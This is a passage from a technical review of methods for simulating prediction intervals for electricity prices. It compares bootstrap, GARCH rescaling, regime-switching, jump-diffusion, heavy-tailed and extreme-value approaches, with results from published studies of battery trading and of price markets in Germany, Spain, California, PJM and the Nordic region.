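Weron and Maciejowska also forecast the daily profit of a battery that buys one megawatt-hour in one hour and sells it later the same day. The profit depends on the difference between two prices, so the forecaster needs to know how the errors in the two price forecasts move together. Historical simulation and the other two error-based methods account for this by adding all 24 hourly errors from the same past day to the price forecasts. The quantile regression does not link the hours, so Weron and Maciejowska assumed that the hours were independent.

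The table shows the average coverage of 95% profit intervals over all 276 pairs of hours. It also shows the battery's profit as a share of the profit with perfect foresight, when each trade cost 40 EUR/MWh, similar to German grid fees for energy-intensive industry.

| Method | Interval coverage, Germany | Interval coverage, Spain | Profit earned, Germany | Profit earned, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
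| In-sample errors | 91.6% | 92.7% | 83.8% | 64.1% |
| Historical simulation | 93.8% | 94.3% | 80.1% | 63.3% |
| Quantile regression | 97.6% | 98.4% | 80.1% | 63.5% |
| Repeated splits | 95.2% | 95.7% | 84.3% | 63.4% |
| Repeated splits, averaged | 94.7% | 95.0% | 85.5% | 67.0% |
| Point forecast only | – | – | 83.0% | 61.4% |

The quantile regression's price intervals were too narrow, but its profit intervals were too wide. When a forecast is too low for the whole day, the errors in the buying and selling prices largely cancel out. A simulation that draws each hour's error independently doesn't reproduce this.

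For each day, the trading strategy chose the pair of hours with the highest median profit and stayed out of the market if the probability of a loss was above a threshold. The point-forecast strategy stayed out if it predicted a loss. The averaged version of repeated splits earned more than the point-forecast strategy, by about 1,600 EUR per megawatt-hour of battery capacity in Germany over three years and about 1,400 EUR in Spain. It also did better on bad days, with the 5% quantile of profit on trading days rising from −21.77 to −13.82 EUR in Germany and from −27.88 to −21.42 EUR in Spain.

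These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Weron and Maciejowska report results for the threshold that earned the most during the test period, which a trader could not have known in advance. Without the 40 EUR/MWh cost, trading was worthwhile on almost every day, and the probabilistic forecasts made little difference. The averaged version of repeated splits then earned 90.9% of the perfect-foresight profit in Germany, compared with 90.4% for the point forecast, and slightly less than the point forecast in Spain.

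Better coverage did not always mean more profit. In-sample errors gave the worst price coverage, but when the trading cost was included, the trading strategy earned more with them than with historical simulation in both countries. It uses the median and the probability of a loss, which depend more on an accurate point forecast than on the outer bounds of a 95% interval.

Lebedev and colleagues found a similarly loose connection in their battery test, which used interval bounds as price limits for buying and selling. Total profit was highest at a nominal coverage of about 50% for the neural networks, and at 85% to 90% for the regressions that used quantile regression averaging or a changing variance. Wider intervals ruled out too many trades.

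### When volatility changes

Drawing past errors with equal probability assumes that tomorrow's error comes from the same distribution as every past error. *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026), a paper on software for prediction intervals, says that bootstrap methods in general make this assumption. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh on calm days, which are four out of five, and 30 EUR/MWh on the rest. A 90% interval from the pooled errors extends 23.7 EUR/MWh to each side of the forecast. It covers 98% of prices on the calm days and 57% on the others, which averages to 90% over all days.

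Historical simulation adapts slowly to a lasting change. If the standard deviation of normal errors suddenly doubles, a 95% interval based on the previous 182 days covers only 67% of prices at first. After 91 days, when half of the errors come from the new period, coverage has risen to 90%. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves fewer errors for estimating the bounds.

Rescaling makes old errors usable under current conditions:

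1. Estimate the standard deviation s of the error for each past day, given what the forecaster knew at the time.
2. Divide each residual by that day's s.
3. Predict s for tomorrow.
4. Draw a rescaled residual, multiply it by tomorrow's s and add it to the point forecast.

A residual of 36 from a day with an s of 30 is divided by 30 to give 1.2. If tomorrow's s is 10, multiplying 1.2 by 10 gives a simulated error of 12. In the example with calm and volatile days, this scaling would give 90% coverage on both kinds of day if the estimates of s are right. In finance, the method is called filtered historical simulation.

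The estimates of s can come from a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and the latest squared error. Take the equation

s²(t+1) = 5 + 0.15e²(t) + 0.80s²(t),

which has a long-run standard deviation of 10. After an error of 40 on a day with an s of 10, tomorrow's variance is 5 + 240 + 80 = 325, and s rises to 18. The interval becomes 80% wider overnight. For simulations over several days, the forecaster recalculates s along every path, so a large simulated error on the first day widens the distribution for the second. Forecast residual load can also enter the equation for s, which widens the interval before a windless evening and not only after a large error.

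Rescaling does not make the errors normal. Lebedev and colleagues combined a regression with GARCH and normal errors. The model's nominal 50%, 80%, 90% and 98% intervals covered 55.2%, 84.1%, 91.7% and 97.6% of prices. The first three were too wide and the last was slightly too narrow, as normal intervals are when errors have heavy tails. Drawing from the rescaled residuals instead of a normal distribution would preserve the shape of their distribution.

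In block resampling, the forecaster draws a run of, say, seven consecutive days from the past and uses their errors in the original order, which preserves the correlation between days within the run. This matters for quantities that span several days, such as a weekly average price. Suppose daily errors have a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh, with a correlation of 0.5 between successive days that halves with each further day. The error in the weekly average then has a standard deviation of 11.8 EUR/MWh, but drawing the seven errors independently would give only 7.6.

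A year of 364 days contains 358 overlapping seven-day blocks. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer distinct blocks to draw from. Blocks don't help when forecasting only tomorrow's price, because the first day of a randomly chosen block is a randomly chosen day. If volatility is unusually high today, the forecaster has to rescale the errors or choose blocks that began under similar conditions.

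### Letting the coefficients vary

Leave-one-out residuals and historical simulation include the uncertainty in estimated coefficients only as part of the error. A simulation can also include it directly, by repeating the estimation on artificial data. Beyaztas and Shang (2020), in *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series*, describe the procedure, and trace most work on such intervals back to a 1990 paper by Thombs and Schucany:

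1. Fit the model to the real prices and keep the residuals.
2. Run the fitted model with resampled residuals to create an artificial price history as long as the real one.
3. Fit the model again, this time to the artificial history.
4. Return to the latest real prices and simulate forward from them with the new coefficients and newly drawn residuals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take quantiles of the simulated future prices.

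In the earlier two-day example, the coefficient was 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.037 for 364 days of data. One artificial history might give an estimate of 0.66 and another 0.74. With today's transformed price at 1.44, the forecasts for tomorrow would be 0.95 and 1.07, and the simulated errors add further variation around each. Step 4 has to start from the real prices because the forecaster wants an interval for the day after today's price of 90 GBP/MWh, and an artificial history could easily end at 40 GBP/MWh.

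Wu and Politis use a variant that simulates forecast errors. They generate the artificial future with the original coefficients, predict it with the refitted ones and record the difference. They then add quantiles of these differences to the real point forecast to get the interval. For a non-linear model more than one step ahead, each of these predictions is the average or median of many simulated paths, so one interval built from 1,000 histories with 1,000 paths each takes a million paths. Wu and Politis spread their calculations over 30 processors.

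They tested the methods on seven artificial non-linear models, mostly with normal errors of constant variance, and simulated each case 5,000 times. The results below are for nominal 95% intervals in the model where estimation caused the most trouble:

| Observations and horizon | In-sample residuals | Leave-one-out residuals | Refitting, in-sample residuals | Refitting, leave-one-out residuals | True model known |
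|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, one step | 90.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| 50, five steps | 85.3% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| 100, five steps | 90.4% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| 400, five steps | 93.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

With 50 observations, refitting and leave-one-out residuals each helped, and combining them worked best. With 400 observations, the differences between the methods were about the size of the simulation noise. Errors in the coefficients matter more at longer horizons because the simulation applies them again at each step.

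Refitting can also make intervals much wider. In another of the seven models, whose coefficients depend on whether the latest value is above or below zero, the combined method raised five-step coverage with 50 observations from 89.3% to 93.8%, but it also raised the average width from 5.4 to 9.0. An interval from the true model was only 5.7 wide. Some of the refitted models were probably close to unstable, so their simulated paths spread very widely. Wu and Politis reran cases with abnormally large or small predictions, which makes the results for short samples look somewhat better than they would in practice.

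These experiments also assume that the forecaster has chosen the right type of model and that the process never changes. Refitting should add little for an hourly electricity price model with a year of data and few inputs. Refitting is more useful when the fitting window is short or the model has many coefficients.

Average coverage also doesn't show how much coverage varies between datasets. Zhang and Politis simulated many datasets from a linear regression with normal errors, built a 95% interval from each with a bootstrap that also refits the coefficients, and calculated the interval's actual coverage. With 100 observations and in-sample residuals, only 23.6% of the datasets gave an interval with at least 95% coverage, and a quarter gave less than 91.0%. Leave-one-out residuals raised the share with at least 95% coverage to 80.6%. With 1,600 observations, the share was 42.6% for in-sample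 residuals and 54.4% for leave-one-out residuals. Zhang and Politis prove that the share for in-sample residuals tends to 50% as the sample grows, so even with very large samples about half of forecasters would have intervals that cover slightly too little.

A few price spikes can distort the coefficients and then reappear as huge errors in the artificial histories. Beyaztas and Shang give less weight to extreme observations, both when estimating the coefficients and when resampling the residuals. This makes sense for recording errors and other values that should not influence the forecast. But electricity price spikes are real, and reducing their weight in the resampling would remove the errors that matter most for the upper bound. A forecaster could use the weights to estimate the coefficients and still draw from the unweighted errors.

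### Bayesian draws, dropout and network ensembles

Bayesian simulation varies the coefficients without generating artificial histories. The forecaster chooses a prior distribution for the coefficients and the error variance, then combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution. For each simulated path, the forecaster draws coefficients and a variance from the posterior, then draws random errors with that variance.

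For a linear regression with normal errors and the usual uninformative prior, this gives the same interval as the classical formula with the factor 1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x and a Student t distribution with T − k degrees of freedom. With 364 days and 17 coefficients, that distribution is almost normal, so Bayesian simulation captures heavy tails only if the forecaster builds them into the error distribution. Randahl and colleagues warn that Bayesian intervals depend on a careful choice of prior and may not have their nominal coverage in repeated use.

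Drawing exactly from the posterior is impractical for large neural networks, so Lebedev and colleagues tested substitutes that need less computation on German prices. Their basic network has two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. An ensemble consists of several such networks, trained from different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network but switches off random neurons for each forecast, which approximates drawing different networks from a posterior.

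In both cases, the predictive distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the individual normal distributions. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, so the interval widens as the means spread out. If three networks forecast 80, 90 and 100 EUR/MWh, each with a standard deviation of 15, the mixture has a standard deviation of √(225 + 66.7), or 17.1.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (EUR/MWh) | Mean absolute error of point forecast (EUR/MWh) |
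|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 81.5% | 58.8 | 17.2 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 85.8% | 62.9 | 16.6 |
| Dropout, 30 forecasts | 87.4% | 61.4 | 16.1 |
| Evidential network | 13.4% | 6.4 | 15.9 |
| Regression with GARCH | 91.7% | 57.1 | 12.7 |

Dropout raised coverage by 5.9 percentage points while widening the intervals by only 4.5%, partly because the point forecasts also improved. The results for the networks are averages over ten training runs. A single network's coverage had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points across runs, so a forecaster who trained it once could easily get coverage of 78% or 85%. The ensemble reduced the standard deviation to 1.3 points, and dropout reduced it to 1.9.

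The evidential network is designed to avoid multiple forecasts by predicting a distribution for the mean and variance. It had the best point forecasts of the networks, but its 90% intervals contained the price only 13.4% of the time. Lebedev and colleagues suggest that this low coverage may come from a known training problem in which the gradients that guide learning shrink to zero.

Even the ensemble and dropout intervals covered too few of the observed prices. Networks with the same design and training data can produce similar forecasts that are all wrong once the market has changed. Lebedev and colleagues trained their networks on prices up to November 2022 and tested them from December 2023 onward, but they refitted the regressions for every forecast. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of more recent data.

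## Models that can produce spikes

In the earlier asinh example, the probability of the price rising from 90 to above 300 GBP/MWh within two days was about one in eight million. Even a million simulated paths would probably contain no such price. The model has to make spikes likely enough for an interval to reach them. Forecasters have tried to do this by letting the error variance change, adding occasional jumps, switching between a normal and a spiky regime, and giving the errors a heavier tail.

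### Why the upper bound depends on a small probability

Suppose normal prices have a mean of 50 GBP/MWh and a standard deviation of 10, spikes have a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 80, and both are normally distributed. If tomorrow's price is a spike with probability π, its distribution function is

F(x) = (1 − π)Φ((x − 50)/10) + πΦ((x − 250)/80),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. To simulate a price, the forecaster draws a number between 0 and 1. If it is below π, the price comes from the spike distribution, and otherwise from the normal one. The 90% interval then depends on π as follows:

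| Spike probability | Lower bound (5% quantile) | Upper bound (95% quantile) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 34 | 70 |
| 4% | 34 | 73 |
| 5% | 34 | 81 |
| 6% | 34 | 173 |
| 8% | 34 | 225 |
| 10% | 34 | 250 |

The interval excludes the highest 5% of prices. If spikes make up less than 5% of prices, the interval excludes nearly all of them and its upper bound stays close to normal prices. If they make up more than 5%, the upper bound lies among the spikes.

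A year of data is too little to determine whether the true spike probability π is above or below 5%. With 29 spikes in 364 days, the estimate is 8%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points even if spikes are independent. The 95% confidence interval for π is 5.2% to 10.8%, so the upper price bound could be anywhere from 110 to 257 GBP/MWh. Real spikes tend to cluster, so 29 of them provide less information than 29 independent spikes would.

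Marginal coverage is not very sensitive to an error in the spike probability. If the true probability is 8% and the forecaster uses 3%, the interval misses 14.6% of prices instead of 10%. If the true probability is 3% and the forecaster uses 8%, it misses 7.1%. The width changes much more, from 37 GBP/MWh with the 3% forecast to 191 GBP/MWh with the 8% forecast. That difference would be large for a retailer, but a coverage test with a few months of data might not distinguish the two intervals.

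When the spike probability is 8%, the range from 100 to 150 GBP/MWh, which lies between normal prices and spikes, makes up a quarter of the interval but contains only 0.6% of prices.

### Markov regime switching

In a Markov regime-switching model, the probability of a spike depends on the current regime. For example, a normal day might have a 3% chance of being followed by a spike day, and a spike day might have a 60% chance of being followed by another. For each path, the simulation draws the next day's regime with these probabilities, draws a price from that regime's distribution, and repeats both steps for each following day.

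| Forecast | Spike probability | Upper bound of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One day after a normal day | 3.0% | 70 |
| Two days after | 4.7% | 77 |
| Three days after | 5.7% | 156 |
| Far ahead | 7.0% | 204 |
| One day after a spike day | 60% | 361 |

Even without a recent spike, the interval widens with the horizon because the simulated paths have more chances to enter the spike regime. After a spike day, the interval runs from 38 to 361 GBP/MWh, which covers both a second spike and a return to normal prices.

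In practice, the forecaster can't observe the regime and has to infer it from the price, using Bayes' rule. Suppose yesterday was certainly in the normal regime. If today's price is 75 GBP/MWh, the probability that today is in the spike regime is 0.8%, and the upper bound for tomorrow's price is 71 GBP/MWh. If today's price is 85 GBP/MWh instead, that probability rises to 17% and the upper bound rises by about 200, to 273 GBP/MWh.

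*An empirical comparison of alternate regime-switching models for electricity spot prices* (Janczura and Weron, 2010) estimates regime-switching models with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the parameters, uses it to calculate each day's regime probabilities, re-estimates the parameters with these probabilities as weights, and repeats. Every round raises the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum.

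Their base regime, the one for normal prices, follows

X(t) = α + (1 − β)X(t−1) + σX(t−1)^γ z(t),

where X is the price without its seasonal pattern, β is the speed at which it returns to its usual level, and z is standard normal. With γ = 0 the volatility is constant, and with a positive γ it rises with the price. Prices in the spike regime are independent draws, so a spike leaves no trace in the base regime once it is over.

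Early models of this kind described the logarithm of the price, and Janczura and Weron point out a flaw in them. On the log scale, a sudden fall to a very low price is as extreme as a spike. The estimation put both in the same regime, and the average "spike" was sometimes lower than the average normal price. A simulation from such a model spreads its spike probability over prices that are too low. They reduce the problem by modelling prices directly and requiring every spike to be above the median, with

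spike price = median + exp(μ + sz).

Several versions of a regime-switching model were fitted to average daily prices from Germany, the PJM market in the eastern United States, and New England, for 2001 to 2005 and 2005 to 2009. The two-regime model for prices with constant base volatility failed a test of its fitted distribution in both German periods. With a third regime for sudden drops, the model passed at the 5% level in all six samples, for both prices and log prices. These tests used the same data as the estimation, so they are evidence that the model describes those data well, but not that its intervals would have good coverage in a later period.

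The estimates for Germany from 2005 to 2009 also show that a statistical "spike regime" can mostly describe periods of moderately high prices, with few spikes in the ordinary sense. The German regime accounts for 17% of days, and a day in it has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so an average stay lasts ten days. Half of its prices are less than about 18 EUR/MWh above the median, and only 1% are more than about 105 EUR/MWh above it.

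The spike regime's tail comes from a lognormal distribution. A Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off as a power of the price, fitted the regime badly in all six price samples. Janczura and Weron also cite an earlier study of Nord Pool prices in which Pareto spikes were too large. A Pareto distribution is highest at its minimum, whereas prices in this regime cluster a little above the median, so it fits most of them poorly despite its heavy tail.

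Regimes can also produce negative prices. Paraschiv, Fleten and Schürle (2014), in *A spot-forward model for electricity prices with regime shifts*, start from the forward price f for each hour, which they derive from futures contracts, and set

- price = f·exp(r) in the base regime, where r follows an autoregression;
- price = f·exp(a) + u in the upper spike regime;
- price = f·exp(−b) − v in the lower spike regime.

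The limits a and b are positive estimated parameters, and u and v are exponentially distributed. If f is 40 EUR/MWh and b is 0.7, the lower spike regime starts at 19.9 EUR/MWh. If v has a mean of 25 EUR/MWh, a simulated price in that regime is negative 45% of the time. The base regime cannot produce a negative price, because f·exp(r) is always positive.

Paraschiv and colleagues use separate transition probabilities for different hours, days and seasons, and rule out a direct move from one spike regime to the other. They report a significantly better fit than classical time series models, both during and after the estimation period. An exponential distribution has no floor, so forecasters today would also have to cut off simulated prices at the legal limit.

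### Forecasting when a spike is likely

Constant transition probabilities miss much of what a forecaster knows. A windless winter evening is more likely to have a spike than a windy Sunday, even if the previous day was normal in both cases. The spike probability can be a logistic function of forecast residual load R:

π = 1/(1 + exp(−(c + dR))).

If this gives 0.5% for the Sunday and 20% for the evening, the upper bounds in the two-regime example are 67 and 304 GBP/MWh.

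Janczura and Weron describe two models that use data other than past prices to predict spikes. Mount and colleagues let the transition probabilities depend on the reserve margin, which is the spare generating capacity above demand. Their model predicted PJM spikes from 1999 and 2000 well if the margin was measured accurately. Traders often can't see the reserve margin, so Huisman used temperature for the Dutch market. Spikes became more likely when the temperature was far from its average, but temperature was less informative than the reserve margin.

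Actual bids can replace the logistic function. The supply-curve simulation of Steinbakk and colleagues also gives the probability of exceeding any chosen price, and these probabilities were reliable enough on Nord Pool data for a warning system. *Prediction Interval Construction Method for Electricity Prices* (Lu, 2025) generates prices with a conditional generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce scenarios that another can't distinguish from real data. Although this generator is flexible, Lu adds a separate mechanism for spikes that depends on how volatile the weather variables are.

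### Jump diffusion

A jump-diffusion model has one regime and adds occasional jumps to it. In its simplest daily form,

X(t+1) = X(t) + β(m − X(t)) + σz + qJ.

Here m is the usual price level, J is the size of a jump, and q is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise. Each simulation step draws z, then q, and then J if q is 1. If the price starts at a normal level, the distribution one day ahead has the same two-part shape as in the regime example.

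The difference appears after a spike. Suppose m is 50, σ is 10, β is 0.3, the jump probability is 3% and today's price has jumped to 250 GBP/MWh. The model moves the price only 30% of the way back to m each day, so the 90% interval for tomorrow runs from about 174 to 210. If the shortage is over and the price returns to 50, the interval misses by more than 120 GBP/MWh. A β close to 1 would bring the price back within a day, but it would also remove ordinary fluctuations within a day, when they often last for several.

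One remedy is to let jumps fade faster than other price movements. Janczura and Weron cite a comparison on German prices from 2000 to 2003 in which a model with separate fading speeds for the two still fitted much worse than a regime-switching model. More recently, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), Muniain and Ziel simulate spikes with a pair of linked jump components in the residuals of a price model.

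Jumps in the simple model are also independent, so a spike today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. The same review describes a model by Herrera and González that uses a Hawkes process, in which each spike temporarily raises the probability of further spikes.

### Thresholds and changing volatility

A threshold autoregression also has two regimes, but an observable variable v determines which one applies:

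X(t+1) = a₁ + b₁X(t) + s₁z if v ≤ T, and a₂ + b₂X(t) + s₂z if v > T.

The variable v could be forecast residual load or a recent change in the price. Because the forecaster knows v in advance, tomorrow's regime is certain, so the price distribution is normal and needs no simulation. If the tight regime has a mean of 110 GBP/MWh and a standard deviation of 60, its 90% interval is 11 to 209. The model widens the interval on the right days, but the interval is still symmetric, and its lower bound is much too low for a tight evening. Further ahead, v may depend on simulated prices, and different paths can end up in different regimes. The forecaster must also choose v before fitting the model, and a poor choice leaves spikes in both regimes.

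GARCH changes the width of the interval continuously. The error is e(t) = s(t)z(t), and s² follows the recursion given earlier. If z is normal, the interval for tomorrow is again symmetric. On a calm day the model still gives a spike almost no probability, and the interval widens only after the first spike.

The interval can then stay wide for too long. With the earlier coefficients of 5, 0.15 and 0.80, an error of 200 GBP/MWh on a day when s is 10 raises s to 78. The next 90% interval extends 128 GBP/MWh to either side of the forecast. Even if the forecasts for the following seven days are perfect, s is still 36. This suits a crisis that lasts for weeks, but the intervals would be far too wide after a single windless evening.

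Early evidence on GARCH for electricity prices was mixed. Misiorek and Weron (2006), in *Interval forecasting of spot electricity prices*, found that GARCH significantly improved the intervals of linear models. In a related study of Californian prices that year, it generally made point forecasts worse. Both results can hold because a few spikes can distort the coefficients of the price equation while the changing variance still improves the width of the intervals.

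### The California test of 2000

*Point and Interval Forecasting of Spot Electricity Prices* (Misiorek, Trueck and Weron, 2006) is the best-known test of simulated regime-switching intervals. It compared linear, GARCH, threshold and Markov models on hourly prices from the California Power Exchange. The test covered 35 weeks from April to December 2000, just before the market collapsed. Prices were fairly calm for the first ten weeks and extremely volatile for the rest. The price cap fell from 750 to 500 and then to 250 USD/MWh during the test.

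They calculated most intervals with formulas. For the Markov model they simulated 1,000 prices for every hour and took quantiles. These are the shares of prices outside the nominal 90% intervals, where 10% would be correct:

| Model | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov regime switching, simulated | 26.8% | 29.5% |
| Threshold autoregression | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| Linear regression with normal errors | 13.9% | 13.6% |

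The last row comes from *Heavy tails and electricity prices* (Weron and Misiorek, 2007), a follow-up on the same data. The only model that could produce a spike on any day had by far the worst coverage.

Chance doesn't explain this. The first ten weeks have 1,680 hours, and if hits on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the miss rate is about 2 percentage points. The Markov model's miss rate is about eight standard errors from 10%, while the threshold model's is within one. Simulation noise from 1,000 draws is also far too small to explain it.

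The comparison was uneven because the Markov model had no demand variable and used fewer past prices than the other models. The linear regression used the price at the same hour one day, two days and a week earlier, the previous day's lowest price, and forecast demand. Missing inputs hurt point forecasts, but they should not by themselves make intervals too narrow, because a model without demand also has larger errors in the fitting period, which widen its intervals. The follow-up study confirms this for the linear regression, whose 90% intervals missed 14.1% and 13.5% of prices without demand, almost the same as with it. Missing inputs hurt coverage only if the input behaves differently in the test period or if the simulated distribution doesn't include the extra errors.

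Underestimating the spike probability is also too small an error to explain the missed prices. In the two-regime example, a forecaster who assumes a 3% spike probability would miss 26.8% of prices only if spikes actually occurred on 21% of days. Weron and Misiorek mention that the Markov model's 50% intervals were also too narrow. The bounds of a 50% interval lie among ordinary prices, so the spread of the base regime was probably too small.

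Regime switching can make prediction intervals too narrow. The spike regime absorbs the largest errors in the fitting period, which leaves the base regime with a small standard deviation. If the whole market then becomes more volatile, ordinary prices fall outside the base regime's range, and the spike regime's probability is too low to compensate. A linear model with normal errors has only one standard deviation, which past spikes inflate. The misclassification that Janczura and Weron describe may also have contributed to the narrow intervals.

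The result is therefore evidence against one early Markov model with few inputs, fitted to a calm market, and doesn't show that intervals simulated from regime-switching models must cover too few prices. *Electricity Price Forecasting using Sale and Purchase Curves* (2015) used a regime-switching model as a benchmark and found it generally able to cover price spikes, because its predictive distribution is a mixture. But it judged this from plots of a few selected days, and the benchmark still did not predict the spikes well on those days.

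The threshold model also did well on only part of the distribution. In the follow-up, its 99% intervals performed about as well as those of two heavy-tailed linear models, which missed between 2% and 4.4% of prices instead of the intended 1%.

### Skewed and heavy-tailed errors

A simpler change is to keep the linear regression and replace its normal errors. Weron and Misiorek tried three alternatives. The hyperbolic and the normal inverse Gaussian (NIG) distributions have tails heavier than the normal but still roughly exponential. To simulate an NIG error, the forecaster draws a random variance V from an inverse Gaussian distribution and sets

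e = μ + βV + √V·z.

V is small on most days and occasionally very large. A non-zero β skews the distribution, because large variances then come with a shift in one direction. The third alternative, the stable distribution, has power-law tails and infinite variance.

The models with forecast demand missed these shares of prices in weeks 11 to 35:

| Errors | 50% interval (50% expected) | 90% interval (10% expected) | 99% interval (1% expected) |
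|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46.1% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Hyperbolic | 58.9% | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| NIG | 65.0% | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Stable | 65.4% | 19.3% | 0.6% |

Heavier tails brought the 99% intervals much closer to their nominal coverage but worsened the coverage of the other two. The calmer first ten weeks show the same pattern. A heavy-tailed distribution can fit both the sharp peak of the past errors and their extremes, so its central intervals are narrow. If typical errors then grow, too many prices fall outside those intervals. Past spikes had inflated the normal distribution's single standard deviation, and the extra width happened to help in the test period. None of the four error distributions could adapt to a change in volatility.

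Weron and Misiorek consider NIG errors a reasonable alternative, but not worth the computing time. Computing time matters much less today, but normal errors would still have worked better for 90% intervals, which is a stronger objection to NIG errors.

*A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) lets the shape of the distribution change from hour to hour. One of its candidates is Johnson's SU distribution, which has four parameters. In its standard form a price is

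P = ξ + λ sinh((z − γ)/δ),

where ξ sets the location, λ the scale, γ the skewness and δ the weight of the tails. Each can depend on inputs such as forecast demand. The simulation works out the four parameters for the hour in question and then draws z.

With ξ = 80, λ = 15, δ = 1.2 and γ = −0.5, the 90% interval runs from 63 to 124 GBP/MWh, and the 99% quantile is 158. If a tight supply forecast lowers γ to −1, the interval becomes 72 to 147, and the 99% quantile rises to 199. The upper bound rises by 23 GBP/MWh and the lower one by only 8. Changing the standard deviation of a normal distribution can't produce this shift.

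Letting all four parameters of Johnson's SU distribution vary gave the most robust forecasts in both tails. The improvements at extreme quantiles were statistically significant in many hours, while the best models hardly differed in their point forecasts. The lower tail was harder to forecast, and a naive benchmark did not differ significantly there from a version of Johnson's SU with fewer varying parameters. At the 1% quantile, the benchmark beat the normal distribution. These comparisons of quantile forecasts don't establish that the intervals had their nominal coverage.

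### Twelve models and the effect of calm periods

The forecaster can also leave the error distribution unspecified. Weron and Misiorek (2008), in *Forecasting spot electricity prices*, compared twelve models on hourly prices from California and the Nordic market. There were six types, each with and without an outside variable:

- a linear autoregression;
- the same autoregression fitted after replacing spikes with less extreme prices;
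- a threshold autoregression;
- a jump diffusion;
- two semiparametric autoregressions, which have the same linear equation but make no assumption about the shape of the errors.

The semiparametric models generally gave better point and interval forecasts than the others, and Weron and Misiorek judge them the most likely to do well under different market conditions. Including demand as an outside variable generally helped in California, but including air temperature did not always help in the Nordic market.

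In the smoothed version of the semiparametric model, the coefficients maximise a likelihood based on the estimated density of the residuals. Under least squares, a few spikes could strongly affect the coefficients because their errors are squared. If the estimated density has a long tail, a large error is less improbable and so affects the coefficients less. The interval then comes from the quantiles of the residuals.

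Nowotarski and Weron (2013), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, tested this model again on 114 days of PJM prices, from September 2011 to January 2012. The linear model also took its intervals from residual quantiles, so only the coefficients differed:

| Model | Coverage of 50% interval | Average width (USD/MWh) | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width (USD/MWh) |
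|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary fit | 69.7% | 8.6 | 96.1% | 21.3 |
| Linear, smoothed non-parametric fit | 56.5% | 6.1 | 94.2% | 20.7 |

The non-parametric fit gave narrower intervals and coverage closer to nominal at both levels. Most of the gain was in the middle of the distribution. At the 90% level, the average width fell by less than 3%.

Both models' intervals covered too many prices, the opposite of what happened in California. Nowotarski and Weron suggest that prices were less volatile in the test period than in the fitting period. *Point and interval forecasting of wholesale electricity prices* (Weron and Misiorek, 2006) had earlier reported the same problem with Nord Pool prices. Non-linear regime-switching models outperformed linear ones, but the intervals of all models were too wide in calm periods. Whatever its shape, a distribution of past errors that doesn't change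 with conditions will cover too much after a volatile fitting period and too little after a calm one. Allowing for spikes doesn't solve this unless the model also predicts when they are likely.

Replacing spikes before fitting, as in the second of the six types, can improve a model's coefficients, but the errors in the simulation should still come from the original prices. If the forecaster draws them from the filtered prices, the model can no longer produce the spikes that the filter removed. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* replaces spikes in the Australian market, where extreme spikes made forecasts of the quantiles between 0.025 and 0.975 less accurate. The method identifies spikes relative to recent medians or quantiles, because a fixed threshold would become outdated as prices change, and replaces each spike with the latest price that was not one.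 The two best entries in the 2014 forecasting competition also filtered prices in some way.

### Errors larger than any in the past

Extreme value theory offers a way to extend resampled errors beyond the largest past error. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. If u is the threshold and ζ the share of past errors above it, the probability of an error above x is

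P(e > x) = ζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ), for x ≥ u.

Here β is a scale parameter and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential, and at ξ ≥ 1 the mean is infinite. The simulation needs one extra step:

1. Draw a past error at random.
2. If it is at or below u, keep it.
3. If it is above u, draw a number U between 0 and 1 and replace the error by u + (β/ξ)(U^(−ξ) − 1).

Suppose the largest 18 of 364 errors, about 5%, are above 40 GBP/MWh, and the largest is 180. With β = 30 and ξ = 0.3, an error above 180 has a probability of 0.27%, so it would occur about once a year. Ordinary resampling gives it a probability of zero.

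The new tail does not change the usual 90% interval, because that interval's upper bound is the 95% quantile, u, and the simulation changes only errors above u. The tail does affect 99% intervals, the average cost of extreme days, and anything else that depends on how far prices exceed the threshold.

Those quantities are hard to estimate from 18 errors. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√18, or 0.31, so values of 0 and 0.6 are both about one standard error away:

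| ξ | 99% quantile of the error | 99.9% quantile of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 157 |
| 0.3 | 102 | 263 |
| 0.6 | 121 | 513 |

A lower threshold leaves more errors for estimating the tail but makes the generalised Pareto approximation less accurate. Pooling neighbouring hours also adds errors, but they are not all independent, because one evening of tight supply can produce several extreme ones. Simulated prices above the legal cap must be reduced to the cap, which also keeps the average finite when ξ is large.

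The tail should also change with volatility. In 2000, McNeil and Frey proposed a method for financial returns that rescales the errors with GARCH, as in filtered historical simulation, and fits the Pareto tail to the rescaled errors. *Tail Risk of Electricity Futures* (2022) cites this method. If the values in the example were rescaled errors, with a threshold of 1.6 and a β of 1.2, the 99% quantile would be 4.1 standard deviations, or 41 GBP/MWh when tomorrow's s is 10 and 123 GBP/MWh when it is 30. Chan and Gray applied extreme value theory to the value at risk of daily electricity prices in 2006.

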